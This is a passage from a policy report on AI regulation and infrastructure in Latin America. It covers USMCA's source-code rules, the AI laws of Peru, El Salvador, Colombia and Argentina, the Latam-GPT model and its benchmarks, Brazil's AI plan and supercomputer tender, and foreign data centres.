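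Chapter 19 does not apply to government procurement, so a Mexican ministry buying an AI system could require access to its code or weights in the tender, though the developer could decline to bid. The source-code article also does not protect software owned by a Chinese company such as DeepSeek, unless the owner is a subsidiary set up under American or Canadian law.

Two other rules in the chapter affect AI. Article 19.12 bars Mexico from requiring American companies to use servers in Mexico as a condition of doing business there, which rules out a common digital sovereignty measure. Article 19.17 generally shields online services from liability for what others publish through them, but not for content the service helped to create. Because a chatbot generates its own answers, its developer would have difficulty claiming that protection. Brazilian authorities made a similar argument about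 Grok.

### The arguments over source-code rules

Companies worry that a government that sees their code will copy it or leak it to a local competitor. Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission Fact Finding Investigation* notes that some countries require access to code as a condition of doing business, and that American trade officials treated the practice as part of forced technology transfer in China. A government can also use security as a pretext for protectionism by requiring only foreign software to pass an inspection. Article 19.16 makes that harder while leaving regulators free to investigate particular cases.

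American industry wants to keep and expand the rules. The trade association CCIA (2025) told the US government that most of its members typically earn over half their revenue abroad and need enforceable trade rules. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the protection of code and algorithms among the chapter's most important commitments and treats the exemption for government procurement as a flaw. Without that exemption, Mexico would lose its clearest lawful way to ask for more than documents.

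Critics object that the exception works only after a regulator has something to investigate. An agency that wants to know whether a credit-scoring program discriminates may need to read its code before thousands of people are refused loans. The clause also benefits Mexico much less than the United States, because Mexico has no frontier developer whose secrets need protecting there. In this field, Mexico accepts a limit on its own regulators and gets little in return except the wider trade agreement. In October 2023 the United States itself withdrew its support for a similar rule at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies.

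The critics' case against Article 19.16 is strong for ordinary software but weaker for frontier models. Reading a credit-scoring program can reveal the rule that rejects an applicant, but the code that runs a large neural network reveals little about whether the model will help someone attack a power grid. Testing the model provides better evidence, which Article 19.16 leaves Mexico free to demand. A greater risk is that officials, unsure how a trade panel would treat model weights or training records, will leave useful requirements out of the law to avoid a dispute with the United States.

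### The 2026 review

USMCA was due to run for 16 years, with a review after six to decide whether to extend it for another 16. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend it (Brookings, *USMCA fails to renew*, 2026). The agreement stays in force until 2036 unless a country leaves earlier (Mendoza, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, 2026), and the three governments must now review it every year.

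As of 18 October, the review had not changed Chapter 19. When Mexico and the United States met in July for the first time after the refusal, their priorities were steel, cars and agriculture (Suárez, 2026, *US and Mexico kick off USMCA’s first annual review*). The closest item to a digital subject on the official list was electronic payments. CCIA has also pressed Washington to challenge Mexico's rules on cloud services for financial companies, which could affect banks that use foreign AI models through a cloud provider.

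In the public debate around the talks in late July, commentators and interest groups argued over whether duties to report AI incidents and document safety measures conflict with Article 19.16. ICPA found no formal proposal on source code, weights or access to training data, but it says the governments might eventually negotiate a side letter on weights. A letter that defined weights as source code would resolve the uncertainty over their status in developers' favour. One that expressly allowed safety documentation and testing would give Mexican legislators more confidence to require them.

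Mexico's economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, said in October that he expected the next round of talks before the end of the year but had no date. Submissions to the US government for the 2027 review close on 12 January, so American companies will have submitted their demands about Mexico's digital rules at about the time the forums begin.

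## Peru, El Salvador, Colombia and Argentina

Mexico accepted limits on what its regulators can demand from software companies as part of a trade agreement. El Salvador has put even tighter limits on its own AI agency to attract developers. Peru has adopted binding rules but no fines for breaking them. Colombia has let two general AI bills lapse in about a year. Argentina has no AI law and offers large investors tax breaks. Peru, El Salvador, Colombia and Argentina do not require frontier developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

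### Peru: binding rules without fines

Peru passed Law 31814 in July 2023. The law consists mostly of principles and makes the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation (SGTD), part of the prime minister's office, the national authority on AI. The detailed rules are in the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025), which took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). CELE, a research centre on freedom of expression in Buenos Aires, finds that the regulation broadly follows the EU's risk-based model.

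The regulation bans manipulation, mass surveillance without a legal basis, discriminatory scoring of people, autonomous lethal systems in civilian life, and the use of profiling to predict that someone will commit a crime. It also bans live biometric identification in public places, but with wide exceptions that cover preliminary investigations of crimes including murder, extortion, money laundering and illegal mining.

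High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and dismissal, assessing schoolchildren, medical diagnosis, access to social programmes and running critical infrastructure. All other uses count as acceptable risk, according to *IA en el Perú* (2025), by the Peruvian digital rights group Hiperderecho.

A company that develops or deploys a high-risk system must tell users in advance what it does and what kinds of decisions it can make. The company must also keep an up-to-date record of the system's data sources, logic and expected social effects. In fields such as health and finance, trained staff must be able to stop or overrule the system. Impact assessments are compulsory for public bodies but voluntary for companies, and SGTD is to promote awards for companies that carry them out.

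Peru's regulation defines a developer as anyone who designs, programs or trains an AI system, which includes companies like OpenAI. But its private-sector rules cover organisations that belong to the country's "national digital transformation system", and it has no clause on companies that serve Peruvians from abroad. It also has no category for general-purpose models. A bank in Lima that builds a credit tool on an American model must therefore record data sources that only the developer knows, and the regulation does not require the developer to help.

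The duties arrive in stages, counted from publication on 9 September 2025:

| Deadline | Companies | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance | Executive, Congress, courts and autonomous constitutional bodies |
| September 2027 | Transport, commerce and work; small companies | Regional governments, public universities, state companies |
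| September 2028 | Production, agriculture, energy and mining; microenterprises | Larger local governments |
| September 2029 | All other uses | – |

A general chatbot belongs in the last group, so its provider has until 2029 to meet even the transparency rules. The bans have applied since January 2026.

Enforcement has had little time to begin, and SGTD has few means to enforce the law. It can request information, issue technical alerts and take complaints through a website, but it must refer breaches to other bodies, such as the consumer and competition agency Indecopi or the data protection authority. These can punish only what their own laws cover. A bill published by Congreso del Perú would make breaches of the AI law punishable under each sector's rules. That would help against banks and clinics, but general-purpose models have no sectoral regulator. The decree also allots no new money,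 so each body must fund the work from its existing budget.

### El Salvador: protection from liability

El Salvador made its offer to developers in the *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, 2025), which the legislature passed on 26 February 2025 at President Nayib Bukele's initiative. The law created a National AI Agency (ANIA), whose director the president appoints. Companies that join its register and follow the applicable technical rules receive several protections:

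- Developers and operators are not liable when third parties misuse their tools, provided they can show reasonable efforts to meet safety, ethical and operating standards.
- Research and sandbox tests create no liability unless the company deploys the system commercially or directly interferes with users' rights.
- A company that exports AI is not liable for its use abroad if it complies with export law and treaties.
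- Courts should avoid orders that restrict the use of publicly accessible data for AI, as long as that use respects copyright and privacy.

To qualify for the law's protections, a company must tell people when AI made or drove a decision about them, explain how, and let them challenge it before a human.

The protection against misuse claims covers only developers that make reasonable efforts to prevent misuse. ANIA's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025), the implementing rules, define reasonable efforts as what a prudent company of similar size and resources would do, given the state of the technology. A developer whose frontier model was used by a criminal to break into a Salvadoran bank would probably be protected if it had trained the model to refuse such requests and monitored for abuse, but not if it had released the model without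 safeguards. The clause also applies only when someone misuses the model, so the developer could not rely on it if an AI agent deleted the bank's records on its own.

El Salvador's legal protection does little for a frontier developer outside the country, because a victim in São Paulo or California can sue at home, where the judge has no reason to apply Salvadoran law.

ANIA's rules impose almost no obligations on frontier developers. The rules apply to a foreign service only if it deliberately targets El Salvador and makes decisions that affect residents; being available online is not enough. Providers of general-purpose models, APIs and cloud services do not have to register unless they use the system for one of the listed purposes. The agency may not demand source code, model architecture, weights, raw training data or internal research, or order outside audits of them. This ban has no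 exception for investigations, unlike the source-code clause in USMCA.

In El Salvador, the businesses that use AI bear more of the regulatory burden. An organisation must register if AI is the main factor in its decisions on matters such as medical treatment, credit, jobs, school admission or public benefits. It must also complete an algorithmic impact assessment that includes tests for bias. El Salvador is stricter here than Peru, where a private bank can skip the assessment.

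Enforcement is designed to be lenient. ANIA checks that safeguards exist but does not examine them in technical detail, and companies can certify themselves. A company that breaks the rules first gets guidance and at least 60 days to fix the problem, then a formal notice, and then an order. Only serious and repeated violations go to other authorities, although ANIA can act immediately against a clear and imminent danger. Neither the law nor the rules set a fine. The twelve-month period for registering existing systems ended in the second half of 2026.

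El Salvador's law and ANIA's rules conflict on licensing, which could worry the companies the country wants to attract. The law bars restrictive licences from limiting access to AI models, including their weights, in ways that hold back innovation or competition. ANIA's rules declare proprietary licences fully valid, but they rank below the law, so a court might not follow them.

### Colombia: a policy and two lapsed bills

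CONPES, the council of ministers that approves Colombia's national policy plans, published the country's AI policy, CONPES 4144, on 14 February 2025. The policy runs to 2030. It builds on a 2019 policy and covers research, infrastructure, governance, talent and access to data, according to Digital Watch's *Colombia's national AI policy*. It assigns ministries and other public bodies 106 actions, which CONPES (2025) estimated would cost about 479 billion pesos. That was roughly US$115 million at the time, less than a frontier developer can spend on training one model. The policy directs the government's own work and places no duties on companies.

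Colombia's AI duties were to come from a bill that the science minister filed on 28 July 2025, according to *Informe de ponencia para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley No. 043* (Florez Porras and Montaño Arizala, 2025). The science ministry's summary, *ABC del Proyecto de Ley* (Minciencias, 2025), presents the bill as a way to enable ethical and competitive use of AI. The bill merged more than thirteen proposals and sorted systems by risk. It would have banned covert manipulation and social scoring, and allowed live face recognition in public only when a judge approved it in an urgent case. Systems used for hiring, subsidies, policing or predicting reoffending would have been high-risk. Chatbots would mainly have had to disclose that they were AI. A new authority led by the science ministry would have supervised the system.

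President Gustavo Petro asked Congress to treat the bill as urgent in September 2025, but it never reached a vote. Congress shelved it on 19 June 2026 because it had not passed within two legislative years, according to Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos*. An earlier bill based on the EU's law had lapsed about a year earlier.

The technology industry had asked Congress to drop the 2025 bill. Lozano (2026) recounts in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley para la Inteligencia* that its trade association argued that 91.8 per cent of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and only 2.4 per cent of those use AI. These figures suggest that small companies have a long way to go in adopting AI and might be put off by paperwork, but also that very few of them would have had to comply.

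Legislators immediately tried again. According to a lawyer quoted in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026), one new bill, 025 of 2026, largely repeats the old text, with additions on local knowledge and free competition. Another lawyer quoted there expected the new government not to support the bill in its current form.

That government, led by Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026 and has talked much more about using AI than about regulating it. The president wants Colombia to be Latin America's first "AI-native" country, with a smaller and cheaper state. Radio Santa Fe's *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país* (2026) reports that he appointed David Vélez, the founder of Nubank, as his main unpaid adviser on the subject. His technology minister, Alexandra Falla Zerrate, has called for faster adoption of AI, according to GDA's *MinTIC pide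 acelerar adopción de la IA* (2026).

In November the Colombian government's priorities in Congress included a fiscal adjustment law and an anti-terrorism statute, according to El Espectador's *El Congreso entra en su recta final* (2026). El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026) describes a guide to using AI in state contracting that the public purchasing agency drafted later that month. If the state buys more AI, it will have more chances to put conditions in its contracts.

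Colombia already has some rules that apply to AI. The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce enforces the data protection law and issued instructions on personal data in AI systems in 2024. That year the Constitutional Court also set binding limits on judges' use of generative AI, though not on developers such as OpenAI, after a judge consulted ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's health care.

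### Argentina: an invitation to investors

Argentina has no general AI law either. President Javier Milei, in office since December 2023, presents that as an advantage, arguing that regulation drives innovative companies away. In May 2024 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google, Apple and Meta in California. Demian Reidel, then his chief adviser, promoted Argentina as a future AI hub with plentiful energy, cold empty land and none of the restrictions Europe was adopting.

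Argentina's main legal instrument is an investment law, the Large Investment Incentive Regime (RIGI). Congress approved it in mid-2024, and Decree 749/2024 put it into practice. It is open to projects worth at least US$200 million in sectors that include technology, energy and mining. It cuts the corporate income tax rate from as much as 35 per cent to 25 per cent and guarantees stable tax, customs and currency rules for 30 years. It does not require AI companies to disclose or test anything. The guarantee does not cover AI rules as such, so a later Congress could still regulate the models that an investor runs in the country.

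Milei's government has also sought to use AI itself. In July 2024 the Security Ministry's Resolution 710/2024 set up a unit to apply AI to policing, including analyzing past crimes to predict future ones. The previous government's 2023 recommendations on trustworthy AI are not binding, so the main check on foreign chatbots is the data protection law of 2000. Legislators have filed many AI bills, several with risk levels like the EU's, but neither chamber had passed a general one by the end of 2025. Milei's party gained seats in the October 2025 elections, which made a law he opposes less likely.

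### The four compared

| | Binding AI rules? | Reach over foreign developers | General-purpose models | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Yes, in stages to 2029 | Unclear; no clause on services from abroad | No separate category | First company duties began in September 2026; SGTD cannot fine |
| El Salvador | Yes, mainly for organisations that use AI in important decisions | Only if they target the country and their systems take decisions about residents | Providers exempt from compulsory registration | Grace period ended in 2026; guidance comes before any order |
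| Colombia | No; the national policy binds only the state | Through data protection law | Not covered by any AI law | No AI law to enforce |
| Argentina | No | Through data protection law | Not covered by any AI law | No AI law to enforce |

### Whether light rules bring investment

Niubox (2025), a consultancy that advises companies on regulation, presents El Salvador's law as an alternative route for the region, focused on competitiveness. The reasoning is that companies bring jobs and skills to the places where they build and can avoid places where they might face fines or lawsuits, so a small country with little else to offer can try to attract them with simple rules.

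Most AI rules, however, apply where people use a system, not where the company builds it. A developer that moved its servers to San Salvador would still have to obey Brazilian law for its Brazilian users. It would escape only the rules that depend on location, chiefly copyright rules on training data. The Salvadoran clause on public data is therefore the part of the law most likely to attract a developer, but developers must still respect copyright under it. Training also takes a lot of electricity. El Salvador's whole grid peaks at somewhat over 1,000 megawatts, and the largest AI data centres can use several hundred or more.

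The region's record does not support a strong link between light AI rules and investment. Brazil has the most active regulators and nearly all the region's computing capacity, though its size and electricity supply explain much of that capacity. Argentina had no AI law before Milei either, and only the tax regime and the government's attitude changed under him. OpenAI's data centre project there, announced in October 2025, was tied to the RIGI tax incentives, so it is better evidence that tax breaks attract investment than that light AI rules do.

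El Salvador attracted a frontier developer in December 2025, when it agreed with xAI to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools. The deal gives xAI over a million potential young users but does not require it to build anything in the country. Two months later, Brazilian authorities ordered changes to Grok.

Light rules may matter more to local start-ups, which have no legal department and could not easily move abroad. A year in a sandbox without penalties can help them. Peru and Brazil also offer sandboxes, so a country can provide one without giving up its other rules.

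### Whether the region is racing to the bottom

The opposite worry is that each government will weaken its rules to keep companies from moving to other countries in the region. Brazil's assessments would then look expensive beside El Salvador's self-certification, and industry would use the comparison to press for weaker requirements.

So far the dates do not fit the idea that these countries are loosening their AI rules to compete with each other. Peru published its regulation six months after El Salvador passed its law, and made its rules more detailed. Chile's government has turned away from the European model, but its minister cited the United States and Singapore. Colombia's bill ran out of time, and the industry's recorded argument was about small Colombian companies, not rivals in Peru or El Salvador. Competition is easier to see in taxes, though Chile's Finance Ministry refused the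 science minister's proposed tax break for technology companies.

There is also little regulation for these countries to compete over. Among these cases, only Brazil's bill would set substantial duties for general-purpose models, and it is not yet law. The other rules mostly concern banks, employers and hospitals, which cannot relocate.

A regulatory race would be more dangerous if countries competed by limiting what regulators are allowed to know. El Salvador's ban on regulators requesting model weights or ordering audits does it little harm today, because nobody trains a frontier model there. If a country with enough electricity copied the ban to win a training site, its authorities could not properly investigate an accident there, and a dangerous model could harm people well beyond its borders. Neighbours could restrict the model's sale in their markets, but that would not stop someone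 abroad from using it to attack their networks.

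## Public models, supercomputers and data centres

Latin American governments can build public models and supercomputers to reduce their dependence on foreign companies, or they can host those companies' data centres and hope for some influence in return. By December 2026 the region had one shared public language model, adapted from an American one, and Brazil had not yet bought the supercomputer at the centre of its AI plan.

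### How Latam-GPT was built

CENIA, the Chilean centre behind the regional AI index, coordinates Latam-GPT with about 60 institutions in 15 countries. President Gabriel Boric launched the model on 10 February 2026, a month before he left office, and CENIA published the weights on 1 June.

The Latam-GPT team started from Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters (also called weights) that Meta released in 2024. It continued training the model on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of regional text, then taught it to follow instructions. The text came from 2.6 million documents from 20 Latin American countries and Spain, according to Rivero's *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (2026). The documents include court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and Colombian school textbooks, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and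 the search for AI sovereignty* (2025).

The team adapted an existing model because of the cost of training a new one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Latam-GPT's extra training, with 70 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, needed about 1.26 × 10^23 operations. *Latam GPT* (Florez, 2026), a set of slides by the head of pre-training, gives the training time as six days on 128 Nvidia H200 chips and the cost as about $360,000. Training a model of the same size from scratch on two trillion tokens would have taken 39 days and cost $1.2 million. The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, is about 80 times the computation the team added to Meta's original training.

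CENIA and CAF, the region's development bank, provided most of the $550,000 that the whole Latam-GPT project cost, according to SpaceDaily's *Latam-GPT* (2026). The project is intended to make the region more independent, but it relies on three American companies. The team trained the first version on Amazon's cloud, and the model now runs on Microsoft's. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that Microsoft will cover $250,000 of computing until February 2027. Users must accept Meta's Llama licence, as CENIA notes in the model's documentation.

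CENIA wants to train later versions at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile, which has committed $10 million to a computing centre. In December 2026, Cooperativa's *Congreso Futuro* (2026) still described the centre as a project. CENIA has few other places to train them in Chile, which has only 2.1 per cent of the region's AI chips, according to *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* (Nogales, 2026).

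### How well it performs

CENIA published LatamGPT's weights without test scores. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* (Araujo, 2026) compares the model with the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 70B and two newer, smaller open models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. All the questions were in Spanish, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
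|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO: 104,847 questions on Latin American culture | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque: 500 human-reviewed cultural questions | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX: academic reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Latam-GPT learned some facts from the regional text that the other models lack, but it leads Llama by only two points on CHOCLO. On academic reasoning it scored almost 16 points below Llama. Araujo suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. The team saw a similar decline, from 73 to 63 per cent on MMLU, a widely used general knowledge test, according to Florez's slides. Araujo ran each test once and switched off the newer models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably made Latam-GPT look better by comparison.

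None of these competing models is a frontier model. Gemma 4 31B is small enough to run on a single server, yet it scored 37 points higher than Latam-GPT on academic reasoning, so Latam-GPT's gap with Claude, GPT or Gemini must be larger.

PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, has had similar trouble. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, used Wikipedia to build a multiple-choice test about 20 Latin American countries. PatagonIA answered 82.0 per cent of the Spanish-language questions correctly, compared with 83.9 per cent and 85.4 per cent for the medium and large general models from the French company Mistral. Every model did better on questions about Spain than on those about Latin America, so the gap that Latam-GPT's founders complain of is real, but a stronger general model can close much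 of it without special training.

### What a regional model is good for

Many public services do not need a frontier model. For example, a town in Peru that wants to sort residents' complaints about water, rubbish and street lighting needs software that interprets local expressions, matches each complaint to the right office and costs little per message. The software does not need to prove theorems or write large programs. The town could run an open-weight model on a rented server and keep control of its data and costs.

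Brookings reports that several Chilean municipalities were testing Latam-GPT in late 2025 to reduce school dropout and improve health services. Digevo, a Chilean company, plans to use it in customer service for airlines and shops. Early use was modest. About two months after the model appeared on the sharing platform Hugging Face, the platform's *LatamGPT* listing showed 891 recent downloads.

The Peruvian town could get the same control by using Gemma or Qwen, which are also open, and supplying relevant local documents with each question. Araujo therefore doubts that the weights will be Latam-GPT's lasting contribution. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, an earlier version of the analysis, argues that an adapted model inherits the limits of its base, while good regional data can improve any model. Southeast Asia's equivalent project has dealt with the ageing of its base model by switching to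 newer ones. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes adapting two recent open models from Nvidia, the larger with 120 billion parameters. Latam-GPT could do the same with the data it already has.

A public project could add most in Indigenous languages, since companies have little commercial reason to serve them. Latam-GPT's training text includes some, but CENIA lists only Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported languages. The Inter-American Development Bank has started testing how well AI handles Indigenous languages. *The Performance of Artificial Intelligence in the Use of Indigenous American Languages* (Lucas, Burgueño and colleagues, 2025) evaluated AI in Nahuatl, Aymara, Mapuche, Quechua and Guaraní with the help of expert speakers.

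Rivero objects that OpenAI or Google could cheaply adapt their products to Latin America and remove any advantage the regional model has. If they did, Latin Americans would get better products, and CENIA's published tests would make the improvement easier to measure. But governments would gain no leverage, because developers can download the tests without offering anything in return. Rivero sees the project's value mainly in the engineers it has trained and the links between universities. Whether these benefits last depends on steady funding, and Rivero recalls a South American fibre-optic network, announced in 2009, that governments never built.

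### Brazil's R$23 billion plan

Brazil has more money for AI than its neighbours. The Brazilian AI Plan (PBIA) totals R$23 billion for 2024 to 2028, or about US$4.4 billion according to Udaya News' *Brazil unveils AI strategy focused on social inclusion, digital sovereignty* (2026). The plan's original goals, in *IA para o Bem de Todos*, included one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers and advanced Portuguese-language models trained on national data.

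In October 2025, Luis Fernandes, then Brazil's acting science minister, gave senators a breakdown of AI funding, according to a Senado Federal transcript. AI in companies gets R$13.79 billion, infrastructure and development R$5.79 billion, public services R$1.76 billion and training R$1.15 billion. Support for regulation and governance gets R$103 million, less than 0.5% of the total.

The state itself will pay for less than the headline figure. According to *Plano Brasileiro de IA*, a presentation of the plan, R$12.72 billion is credit, which companies have to repay. Another R$5.57 billion is non-repayable money from the national science fund, and most of the rest comes from the ordinary budget, which Congress decides each year.

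Credit has also moved fastest. Fernandes counted R$5.7 billion in loans to companies: R$4.5 billion from the innovation agency Finep for 596 projects, and R$1.2 billion from the development bank BNDES for 12 larger projects. Grants for research and public data were far smaller, including R$125 million through the research council CNPq, R$98 million for nine research institutes, R$52 million for research infrastructure and R$100 million to connect government databases.

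The best-known national language model is SoberanIA. According to *Soberana AI* (Lambauer, 2025), developers trained it in Brazil on local computers with a Portuguese dataset called Jabuticaba, for uses such as school management and answering citizens' questions. Other Brazilian teams, like Latam-GPT's, have built on existing models. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes GAIA, a four-billion-parameter model based on Google's Gemma 3, and the Curió models, which are based on Llama and have at most seven billion parameters. Models this small are cheap to run on ordinary office hardware, but they are far less capable than frontier models.

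### The supercomputer Brazil has not bought

Brazil's government initially expected to spend R$1.9 billion on its supercomputer. On 12 August 2026, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reported a new plan for two machines, one American and one Chinese. Lula announced the details eight days later. According to Lusa's *Brazil* (2026), the first machine would cost about R$1 billion and reach 7,200 petaflops, or 7.2 × 10^18 operations a second, which would put it in the world's top ten for AI processing. It would stand in a university technology park in Macaíba, near Natal, and start operating in late 2027. Vilela (2026) reports in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* that the money comes from the science fund.

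The second part is a computing facility in Rio de Janeiro. Brazil's research network, RNP, is to set it up with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek for R$1.276 billion over five years. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) adds that the spending also covers chip development. Buying from both sides makes it harder for either Washington or Beijing to cut Brazil off completely. But as Lambauer points out, Brazil imports all its advanced chips, so its digital sovereignty covers data and software but not hardware.

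The purchase of the Macaíba machine then stalled. *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* (Queiroz, 2026) reported that the foundation running the R$959 million tender had moved the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November, after the presidential election. On 29 October the foundation suspended the tender to revise the technical specifications. According to *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* (Queiroz, 2026), bidders must get another 35 working days once the new version appears, which pushes the choice of supplier into 2027. A start in late 2027 now looks optimistic.

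### Planned public computers against one frontier cluster

Mexico announced a public supercomputer, Coatlicue, in November 2025. The government said it would cost 6 billion pesos, then about US$325 million, and take two years to build. It said the machine would have 14,480 AI chips and a speed of 314 petaflops. That is 0.02 petaflops per chip, so the figure probably refers to the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use for weather forecasts. Developers train AI models with less precise numbers, which a current chip processes about a hundred times faster.

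The table therefore compares speeds at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. It assumes that each chip runs at 2.5 petaflops, roughly the speed of Nvidia's GB200 generation, and that Brazil's 7,200 petaflops refers to the same precision. For Arica, home of the University of Tarapacá, it assumes that the entire $10 million is spent on chips at $40,000 each. The frontier example is Colossus 2, the Tennessee cluster that powers Grok, which had about 550,000 chips in September 2026, according to *Elon Musk acelera Colossus 2* (Jofré, 2026).

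| Computer | State | AI chips | Petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaíba, Brazil | Tender suspended | About 2,900 (estimate) | 7,200 |
| Coatlicue, Mexico | Announced | 14,480 | About 36,000 |
| Arica, Chile | Planned | 250 at most (estimate) | About 600 |
| Colossus 2, United States | Operating | About 550,000 | About 1,375,000 |

The three public machines together would have about 3 per cent of the speed of Colossus 2. Brazil's Rio facility has no published speed, but if its budget bought as much computing per real as Macaíba's, the four together would have under 4 per cent. Musk plans to add 660,000 chips to Colossus 2, which would more than double it before any of these public machines opens.

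Brazil's Macaíba computer could still train a large model. Large training runs typically achieve around 40 per cent of a machine's top speed. At that rate, Macaíba would need about 40 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and about 400 days to reach the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. Colossus 2 would reach 10^26 in about two days and could repeat all of Latam-GPT's extra training in about four minutes.

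Researchers would have to share Macaíba with companies and government bodies, so nobody would get the whole machine for 400 days. Macaíba would be more useful for adapting and testing open-weight models, which takes much less computing. This work would give Brazilian experts direct experience of how strong models behave, which they could not easily get through a developer's API.

### Foreign data centres

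Private projects are much larger than the public ones. In December 2025 TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance owns, announced more than R$200 billion for a data centre at Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará, almost nine times the budget of Brazil's AI plan. The Brazilian companies Omnia and Casa dos Ventos are its partners, and Casa dos Ventos is to supply wind power. The first phase needs about 300 megawatts and is due to open in 2027. The site is in an export processing zone, which has its own tax relief.

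The project announced with OpenAI in Argentina is less certain because it rests on a letter of intent, which leaves both companies free to withdraw. OpenAI and Sur Energy signed the letter in October 2025. They aim to build a data centre in Patagonia of up to 500 megawatts, at a cost of up to US$25 billion. Sur Energy would organise the construction and OpenAI would buy computing capacity.

In Chile, Google has run a data centre near Santiago for about a decade, Microsoft opened a group of them in 2025, and Amazon has promised US$4 billion for another, due by the end of 2026. In Mexico, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all opened cloud facilities in the state of Querétaro since 2024. The data centres already open in the two countries mainly serve companies and public bodies that want to store their data nearby or make their applications respond quickly. They can run frontier models for customers,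 but the developers train those models elsewhere.

Brazil tried to attach conditions to such investment through Redata, a tax incentive that Lula created by provisional measure in September 2025. It suspended federal taxes on data centre equipment. In return, companies had to:

- offer at least 10 per cent of their computing capacity to the Brazilian market;
- cover all their electricity demand from clean or renewable sources;
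- use no more than 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour;
- invest 2 per cent of the value of the equipment in research and development in Brazil.

The provisional measure expired because Congress did not convert it into law. The Chamber passed a replacement bill, but the Senate had still not voted on it by 17 June 2026. *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026) reports that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur for the AI bill, PL 2338, urged senators that day to hurry. Ribeiro refused to put the incentive into the AI bill. Combining the two could have let Congress offer tax relief in exchange for obligations on frontier developers, though it might also have delayed both.

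### Whether hosting gives a state any say over the models

A government has authority over buildings, staff and machines on its territory. It can inspect the buildings and machines, cut their electricity or seize them to collect a fine. ByteDance could therefore lose a great deal in Ceará if it ignored a Brazilian order about TikTok.

Influence over a model is harder to get than influence over the company, because a model is a file that the developer can copy to another country. If Chile ordered a data centre to stop running a certain model, the operator could send Chilean users' requests to servers in Texas or São Paulo, where the same model would still run. Officials also cannot tell what a server is computing by looking at it, and the operator may not know what its customers run.

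A training site would give a government more leverage over the developer, because moving a run that uses hundreds of thousands of chips takes time and spare capacity elsewhere, and an interruption delays a valuable product. A host state could make its permit conditional on the developer reporting dangerous test results or letting inspectors visit. None of the Latin American projects is known to be a site for training frontier models. Redata shows that Brazil can write detailed conditions, but they cover capacity, energy, water and research spending, not the models themselves.

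Before construction, a data centre company needs land, a grid connection and tax relief, and the state can bargain over all three. Once the data centre is built, the state gains some leverage because the company can't move the building. But the company can still move the chips, which account for most of the investment, or stop replacing them. Governors also have a reason to defend the investor, because it brings local jobs and tax revenue. With its 30-year tax and currency guarantee, Argentina's government would give up its main financial bargaining tools at the start.

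### Copper and lithium

Chile is the world's largest copper producer, with nearly a quarter of global mine output, and Peru is also among the leaders. Chile and Argentina are major lithium producers. Data centres need copper for wiring, transformers and cooling, and many use lithium batteries for backup power. These countries might therefore seem able to demand something from AI companies in exchange for the minerals.

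Copper accounts for about 1 per cent of the cost of an AI data centre, so doubling its price would hardly affect a developer's plans. A large data centre contains roughly 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. Even at US$15,000 a tonne, that copper would cost about US$400,000, while an AI data centre costs around US$40 million per megawatt with its chips.

Copper also passes through smelters, traders and cable makers before it reaches a data centre, so Chile could not withhold it from OpenAI without withholding it from everyone else. Copper provides about half of Chile's export income, so a general embargo would hurt Chile long before it slowed any AI company. A threat to withhold lithium would be even weaker, because carmakers use far more of it than data centres, which can use older kinds of battery for backup. Minerals are more useful in broad trade negotiations, where a government can ask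 for investment in refining or access to technology.

### Water and electricity

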